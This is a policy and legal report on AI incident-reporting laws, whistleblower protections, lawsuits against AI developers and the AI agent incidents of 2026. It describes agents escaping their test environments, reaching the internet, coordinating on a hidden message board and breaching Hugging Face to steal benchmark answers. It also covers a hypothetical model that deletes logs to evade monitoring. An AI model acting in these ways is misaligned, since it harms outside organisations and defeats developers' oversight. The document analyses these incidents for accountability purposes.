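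The developer could argue that the model was taking a shortcut to finish a coding task, which is bad behaviour but far from a catastrophe. A safety researcher might reply that a model that exceeds its permissions and erases the evidence has already done two of the things it would need to do to cause a much worse event. Engineers who can't trust the logs also can't be sure what else it did. The researcher seems to have the better argument, because the statute lists evading a developer's control as one of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the developer is the first to decide whether the clause applies. If it decides that the clause does not, it has nothing to report and does not have to record its reasons. The clause's wording would also matter for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

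The developer's decision also affects the deadline. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company that investigates for six weeks before concluding that the behaviour was dangerous enough can argue that the 15 days start only then. In New York and Illinois, the time starts once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't wait for its engineers to finish investigating.

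The engineers might retrain the model until the behaviour stops and then release it. The report published with it must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the released model, but no clause expressly requires an account of what an earlier version did. Anthropic voluntarily described the faults of early versions of Claude Opus 4. If the developer never releases the model, it does not have to publish a report on it. The developer may stay silent, but it would break the law by falsely announcing that none of its models had ever evaded its monitoring, if that claim were material.

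In Europe, the developer could argue that it doesn't have to report because none of the listed harms clearly occurred and because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Whether everyday coding work counts as research or development is debatable. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would be much more likely to apply.

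### Employees who speak up

The engineer who found the deleted logs may disagree with a decision not to report them. SB 53's special protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone who works on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when that employee tells certain officials or colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

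Covered employees have strong protection. A company may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures, as OpenAI's exit agreements might have done. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share each quarter's reports with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

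Critics call SB 53's whistleblower protection narrow because it leaves out many people who could notice a danger. It doesn't cover engineers who maintain servers, who may notice deleted logs before the safety team does, or contractors who test models, because they aren't employees. It also doesn't cover warnings about harm to one user at a time, such as a chatbot worsening people's delusions, unless the company has also broken SB 53.

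California's general whistleblower law narrows this gap. Kodama and Chen point out that it already protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of any statute, including SB 53, to a government agency or a supervisor. Whatever her job is, the server engineer can tell the attorney general if she reasonably believes that the company should have reported the incident. She isn't protected if she thinks the company obeyed the law but the model is still dangerous, which could easily happen with a definition as vague as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

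The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law provides much of the missing protection. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee and also lets those employees report to its own emergency agency. California does not include Cal OES, the agency that receives the incident reports, among the permitted recipients.

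European protection is broader. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks acquired through work for the company, provided that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also protected employees whose contracts come under EU law when they report breaches of the AI Act. The Directive also covers people who go public, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

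A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors in every state who report violations or serious dangers to federal officials or Congress. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove that protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

### Objections to the laws

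The most practical complaint is the burden of following several similar laws at once. A company that discovers an incident in 2027 may have to meet three American reporting deadlines and a European one while its engineers are still trying to stop the problem. Lawyers at Skadden already advise developers to work out how to fit Illinois's requirements into the compliance programmes they build for California and New York.

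The state laws limit this burden. They exempt small companies from most of the duties, and they allow developers to use a system card as the required model report and to correct an early incident report later. The texts are so similar that one well-written framework could probably satisfy all three states. The Illinois audit is a new expense, but an ordinary one for companies of this size, which already pay for annual financial audits.

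A White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, though Congress could override one. All three states would let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state judges it to be at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each federal incident report, but California would not, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from developers that follow the federal rule.

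A second objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require plain facts about a product than of laws that require opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online companies to report on how their services might harm children, because the companies would have had to give opinions on a disputed subject. An AI developer could argue that its views on the chance of a catastrophe are also opinions.

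SB 53 is easier to defend, since each developer chooses its own thresholds and mainly has to describe what it tested and found. A statement that a model deleted its logs on a certain date is factual, even if people disagree about what it means. The framework and the risk assessments involve more judgement, so a challenge to them would be more likely to succeed than a challenge to the incident reports.

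For the public, the most important objection is that confidential reports may inform only a few government offices. Supporters reply that some reports describe working attacks, and that companies will write more frankly if rivals and plaintiffs can't read what they write. Officials can also use a confidential report to warn other agencies or help the attorney general decide whether to investigate. The state laws protect the whole report, but these arguments are good reasons to keep technical details secret and weaker reasons to withhold the developer's name or a one-sentence description of what happened.

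Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether Cal OES is doing its job. Outsiders noticed the EPA's backlog of unposted chemical risk reports partly because those reports were supposed to be public. If Cal OES fell behind with its incident reports, the public would have no list to check them against.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out the law. The study, published in November, keeps the reasoning of the California Report, which Singer also worked on. Governments face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reporting laws are supposed to provide the evidence for better decisions later.

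By the time the Carnegie study appeared, a year of AI progress had made the dilemma more urgent. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, dangers that had been hypothetical not long before. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They say California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research. They also say that early choices will shape the system for years, including which companies it covers, how much detail a framework needs, and how officials prioritize incident reports.

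California's SB 53 gives Cal OES no independent way to check a company's summaries, so the agency largely has to trust them. The attorney general can investigate with subpoenas, but investigations take time and usually begin with a suspicion. After the veto, California dropped the 72-hour deadline and the audit requirement. New York and Illinois have since adopted the deadline, and Illinois has also adopted the audit requirement.

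People who understand these rules move between the companies and the government. One of the Carnegie study's authors now works at Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. The study identifies which of them did their work on it before changing jobs. This movement gives Cal OES expertise it badly needs, but it also means that few experts who could judge the system are independent of it.

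SB 53 requires Cal OES to report annually on incidents from January 2027, so the agency did not have to publish any count of incident reports during the law's first year. The attorney general must begin a similar annual report on employees' disclosures at the same time. Both reports must be anonymised. Few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, so a breakdown by month or type of incident could let readers guess which developer was involved. Cal OES may therefore decide that it can safely publish little more than a total.

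## Lawsuits against AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The public cannot read what developers report to Cal OES, but anyone can read a complaint or sit in on a trial. These sources vary in reliability. A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiff has not yet had to prove. Documents that a company hands over are usually genuine, though each side's lawyers choose which lines to quote. Witnesses testify under oath and are cross-examined, but they may misremember or repeat what someone told them. Only a judge or jury can make a finding, and the trial with the most evidence about safety inside an AI developer ended without one on that subject.

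### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying a charity by turning it into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Safety still came up, because OpenAI's founders had promised to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, so Musk's lawyers could present a skipped safety review as a broken promise.

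Thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026, three months before the trial. The passages that drew attention were about money and control. The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft* reports that Brockman asked in his private notes what would take him to a billion dollars, and that Musk worried in 2017 about how to add a profit-making arm without losing the "moral high ground". Brockman testified that money was secondary to the mission. OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of cherry-picking and said the founders' talks had collapsed because Musk demanded majority ownership and complete control.

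More documents became public during the trial. The Verge (2026) lists a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed an AI lab where safety would be "a first-class requirement". The email is good evidence of what he told Musk he intended six months before OpenAI was founded, but not of how the company later tested its models.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said in her own deposition that Altman had wrongly claimed legal approval to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India without that review (Sarkariforms, *Sam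 Altman had a bad day in court*). Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman, whereas McCauley, as an outside director, probably heard about the claim from others.

The reference to India may conflate two incidents. Lawyers at the trial also raised complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety review. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, had told the New York Times in June 2024 about such a test, which he said took place in India in 2022. Microsoft first denied the story, then confirmed it had run a small test with an early version of the model. GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after that test.

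A third witness, David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept the release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer had no knowledge of the release himself. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that the model was released without a review, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the end of two teams. The Superalignment team had studied how to keep advanced AI under human control, and her own AGI Readiness team had studied how to prepare the world for it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) She said about half her team left OpenAI when the team closed. She thought the company would have difficulty achieving its mission without such work.

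Campbell also gave OpenAI's lawyers evidence they could use. She acknowledged that xAI probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did, and she had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023. She said she had expected employees to move to Microsoft otherwise, and she trusted Microsoft less. Musk conceded on cross-examination that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. These concessions weaken Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, but they don't contradict what Murati said about the review.

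Journalists had already reported the main safety episodes.

| Episode | When it happened | First reported | Raised at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India | 2022 | June 2024 | May 2026 |
| Altman's claim that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review | 2023 | March 2025 | May 2026 |
| Closure of the Superalignment team | 2024 | 2024 | May 2026 |
| Closure of the AGI Readiness team | 2024 | 2024 | May 2026 |

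The trial added sworn testimony from an executive who had been present. She repeated what newspapers had attributed to unnamed people, and OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to challenge her. But her testimony concerns whether the company followed its own procedure. Nobody produced a test showing that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, or the review it should have had.

On 18 May 2026 the jury decided, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The cut-off dates for Musk's claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The disputed reviews and team closures came later, so the safety testimony had little bearing on the question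 that decided the case. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk said he would appeal.

Information about safety came out in this case by accident. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, Musk would have had no charitable mission to enforce, and his lawyers would have had no reason to call Campbell.

### Families who sued over chatbots

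Families suing over deaths ask more directly what a developer knew. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had his conversations with the chatbot, which were on his phone, but could not see how OpenAI's systems and staff had assessed them, so that part of their case began as an allegation.

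The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put users' engagement ahead of their safety. Fortune (2025) quotes their lawyer accusing OpenAI of rushing a dangerous model to market. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI already had the technology to end a conversation and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

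OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that a full reading of the history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The two accounts partly agree, because suggesting help that often implies that ChatGPT had in some sense recognised the danger, which is close to what the parents allege. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next and whether it would have made a difference.

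OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it made public. That is a good reason, since the transcripts record a boy's private thoughts. But because they are sealed, outsiders have to judge the case from the passages each side has quoted.

Other families have sued over GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of them, alleges that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety testing to release the model quickly. The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI compressed the tests into about a week. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its staff. The plaintiffs can use discovery to request test plans, results and messages from those weeks, which could settle the matter.

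The cases are moving slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined 13 of them, including the Raines', into one proceeding, partly to handle discovery they all need (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The order put them on hold until a new judge took over. On 4 August, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee (MLex 2026).

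Coordination should help the families in the long run because, unlike most smokers who sued tobacco companies, they can share the documents they get from OpenAI. A separate lawsuit, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, may be another way to get the same documents. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that lawsuit in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

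The best-known cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, ended before any trial. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The founders had worked at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google knew their technology was risky because it had declined to release an earlier chatbot of theirs. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and Google said it had played no part in designing the product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

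In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had by then stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so the lawsuits may well have helped to change the product. But no jury saw the companies' files, and the public did not learn whether any document supported what Garcia had alleged about Google. A parent facing more years in court over a child's death has much better reasons to settle privately than Minnesota's attorney general, who could hold out for the release of the tobacco papers.

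### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general are better placed to insist on publication. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, two months after opening a criminal investigation into advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a university shooting (McLaughlin, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, 2026).

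The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law, so OpenAI's own research matters more to them than to a family like the Raines, who have to show that ChatGPT caused a death. A state alleging deception can compare what a company told customers with what it knew. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states allege OpenAI misled users about how adequately it had tested ChatGPT. The tests are the obvious evidence for or against that allegation.

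So far the states have mostly used evidence that was already public. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that they cite the families' wrongful-death cases and reported cybersecurity incidents. Some of their language goes well beyond this evidence, with Idaho blaming OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states also want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

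OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, so some of the states' examples may describe a product that has since changed. The states respond that adding safeguards does not prove the chatbot is now safe enough.

Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each state sued in its own courts. OpenAI therefore faces eight judges, who may disagree about what it can keep confidential. Separate suits are expensive for the company and wasteful for the courts, but they make it more likely that some of the documents will become public. A single state could make them available to everyone by requiring publication as part of a settlement.

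Newer complaints also draw on press reports. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples from the New York Times, BBC News and ABC News. The California Attorney General likewise pleaded the state's case against OpenAI that month on "information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

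### Chat logs, search tools and disappearing messages

Litigants can obtain through discovery only the records a company has kept. The longest fight over keeping records in an AI case is part of a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The Times wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced those articles. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep these deleted conversations, and OpenAI objected that this would break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. Its general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

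The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, because nearly all of them were unrelated to the case. A protective order keeps the sample from the public.

In July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises their accusations that the company deleted conversation logs and, for two years, concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's output for the newspapers' work. These are claims by an opponent, and OpenAI had earlier defended its deletions as respect for its users' choices. If the accusation about the search tools is true, it may matter more than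 the deletions. Nobody can read 20 million conversations, so the newspapers need a search tool to find relevant material, much as Minnesota used the tobacco companies' own indexes to find documents.

The same logs are evidence about safety. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its users' conversations that about 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The public has learned more about the scale of the problem from this voluntary disclosure than from the lawsuits so far. But outsiders can't check the estimate without a sample of the logs, and they can't see how ChatGPT answered those users.

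Messages between employees can also be deleted. Musk's companies X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple in August 2025, claiming that the use of ChatGPT in iPhones stifles competition. In February 2026 OpenAI told the court that xAI had directed its staff to use services that automatically delete messages, even though it was planning to sue and therefore had a duty to preserve documents. "Destroying evidence was the whole point," OpenAI wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*. OpenAI said it had received no emails or text messages from the other side and asked for a neutral inspector to investigate.

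OpenAI competes with xAI and was defending itself in the case, so its account needs a court's confirmation. The dispute is not about safety, but OpenAI says the practice covered every aspect of xAI's business. If that is true, an engineer's warning about a model would be lost along with messages about sales.

### What reaches a courtroom

All these cases began with someone who could claim a loss: a donor, a grieving family, a newspaper or a state acting for its residents. Many of the findings that worry safety researchers, such as a model deceiving its testers or coming close to helping someone build a weapon, have not hurt anyone, so usually nobody can sue. Attorneys general come closest to filling this gap because they can act against a misleading statement without waiting for a death, but they still need to suspect that the statement was misleading.

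The legal claim also determines which documents the lawyers want. Musk had to show that people broke a promise, so his side used emails, private notes and testimony about who had told what to whom. Experiments would not have helped him much. The cases against Meta revealed surveys and a pilot experiment because the plaintiffs had to show that its products harmed users. The families suing OpenAI have to show something similar, so their cases are more likely than Musk's to reveal test results, if they get far enough before settling.

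Safety results disclosed through these lawsuits will be old by the time they come out. In 2026, the jury in Musk's case heard about a review that OpenAI had allegedly skipped in 2023, for a model since replaced by several newer ones. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, two weeks after the judge joined the 13 cases. Documents about how the company tested GPT-4o could still help the families win compensation and show whether its safety reviews worked, but they will come too late to warn anyone who was using the model.

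## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what each route brought out

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of these incidents from a victim, the developers, evaluators they had invited, journalists and a state attorney general. Several of these sources described the same attack, so outsiders can compare what each route revealed and how long it took.

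The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the incidents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the problems.

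### Who told the public, and how soon

Delays in the table run from the first day of the event.

| Fact | Date of the event | Company knew | Public knew | First route | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Not public | 30 July (three to four months for the earliest) | Anthropic's announcement | The models involved and the number of organisations |
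| OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board | 12 May | Late May (one team) | 5 August (85 days) | OpenAI's talk at a security conference | Outline, then a technical report |
| OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian Medicare data | 18 June | By 10 September | About 23 September (97 days) | News reports | General description |
| An AI agent attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (5 days) | Hugging Face's announcement | Outline, then a technical timeline |
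| The attack came from OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July (10 days) | OpenAI's announcement | Outline, then a technical report |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | 11–13 July | Not public | 26 August (46 days) | Report by invited evaluators | 91 pages |
| An OpenAI agent left its test environment and used an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September (5 days) | OpenAI's announcement | Short account |
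| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times | Mostly not public | Not public | 16 November | California's complaint | A total |

Hugging Face announced the attack quickly but did not yet know whose agent was responsible. It had also detected the intruder and reconstructed the intruder's actions, which a smaller organisation might not have been able to do.

The Australian government learned of the access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened, and the public learned of it 13 days later. It is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the access. On 28 July the company said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but its review was still going on.

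OpenAI noticed the September episode much sooner. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that the company detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The press reported two other incidents involving its models. ABC News, citing officials, reported on 12 October that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 25 October, Reuters reported that Claude had got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in the state of Georgia.

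### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed an agent doing both in late May. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared service. They closed one access route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The staff leading the response did not know about the agents' message board. On 19 July a security alert led to a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the findings to the attack on Hugging Face.

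OpenAI and California give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the activity. OpenAI (2026) initially announced that its own security team had discovered it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a sequence of events, based on OpenAI's conference talk, that explains both accounts. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, found that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

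A reporting deadline would depend heavily on the date it was counted from. If California's 15-day limit applied and was counted from the sighting in late May, the report would have been due around the middle of June, about a month before the attack. Counted from 20 July, it would have been due on 4 August.

The May sighting was also the most useful finding to share, because the attack had not happened yet. But apparently even the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the tests didn't hear about it. A duty to tell outsiders would have helped only if the company had first understood what its own team had seen.

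### What the voluntary reports revealed

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, but did not mention how many agents had taken part. People had assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On 26 August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, reported that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board.

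OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. It had asked METR and Redwood for an analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the attack but leaves out the first messages in May, the Medicare access in June and the alert on 19 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account for those events.

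That account includes findings that reflect badly on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights evidence that the company's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. The state reporting laws require a short statement of what happened, so a developer could comply without looking for causes in its training.

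Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account against Hugging Face's because the two companies kept separate records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own records. Most internal findings have no second record because nobody outside the developer was involved.

Hugging Face could see what the agents did, but not the reasoning they wrote before acting. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical report, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Only OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, and it published extracts a month later. One agent had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the scope of its task. The extracts make it much harder to argue that none of the agents recognised that they were going too far. They don't prove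 Carreira wrong, since an agent can recognise a limit and still have no wish to cause damage.

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders wanted answered, including some from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August reports.

| Question in July | What the public could read by the end of August |
|---|---|
| Did something about the task push the agents to attack? | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among these |
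| How different were the models from those on sale? | They ran with fewer safeguards, and the main one was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach? | A security alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began |
| Had anything similar happened before? | One team had seen warning signs in May, and agents had used a few outside accounts during other tests |

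The last answer was the least complete. In August, a reader could learn a lot about one attack but could not find out how many times OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

### Whether the law required a report

California's was the only reporting law in force in July. Arnold and Llerena examined its definition of a critical safety incident within days of OpenAI's announcement. The attack had injured nobody and caused little financial loss, so only the clause about deceiving the developer could apply, as in the hypothetical case of the deleted logs.

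An incident has to meet each part of that clause:

1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, because the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
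2. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour. This was arguably true, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. The behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest part to satisfy. More skilful agents can do more damage, but that is true of most improvements in AI, and the attack was a long way from a catastrophe as the law defines it.

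They concluded that OpenAI was arguably under no duty to report the attack.

The reports published in August make the third part easier to satisfy. Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and dividing up the work are more worrying than one or two, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The first part is still in doubt. The agents used channels that OpenAI had not authorised, but using a hidden channel does not necessarily involve deceiving someone about it.

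OpenAI had to investigate for more than a month to establish these facts, while the law gives a developer 15 days to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to help officials work out whether an event was dangerous, but the definition requires a report only if the developer can already tell that the event was dangerous. They propose requiring reports of unexpected events and security failures even if nobody was harmed or deceived. They would also give officials the power to ask for more detail afterwards.

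OpenAI may have sent California a confidential report anyway, but the public can't look it up.

### What the subpoenas brought out

By early August, a coalition of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI demanding transparency, which they could do without settling whether the attack was reportable. They believed the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

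Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, the Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which contains 16 requests. It requires OpenAI to produce every document about the attack and the testing that led to it, and about any other case in which an OpenAI agent entered a system without permission. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to identify who destroyed it, when and why. For any document it withholds as privileged, it has to list the date, author and recipients. Minnesota's lawyers spent years getting comparable information from the tobacco companies.

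Alabama's lawyers relied heavily on what was already public. Four of the 16 requests quote OpenAI's July announcement or a Reuters story from the same week. One concerns notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, which the lawyers knew about only because Reuters had reported them. The subpoena also refers to a Hugging Face report as it stood on 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its full account.

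Another request to OpenAI is for the names of all employees who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. It could reveal the May sighting and anything similar. But employees who expect the state to collect their names may put fewer concerns in writing, as some of Meta's researchers seem to have done after the leaks there.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on the 30th. He said it asked "additional questions" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), so the state had evidently asked some before. He sued on 16 November.

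His complaint made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control. According to IBTimes UK, the state counted 27 such incidents that OpenAI had reported publicly by then. If both counts are based on the same definition, OpenAI had published at most about a third of these incidents.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This makes the others sound equally serious, but the total doesn't show how serious each one was, and some may have been trivial.

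Most of the other numbers in the complaint had already been published. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state cites the 1,200 agents on the message board, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face and the 17,600 actions. METR, Redwood and Hugging Face had all published these figures by the end of August. The investigation's main new finding was that there were many more incidents than anyone outside OpenAI had known about.

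Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that his office says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions.

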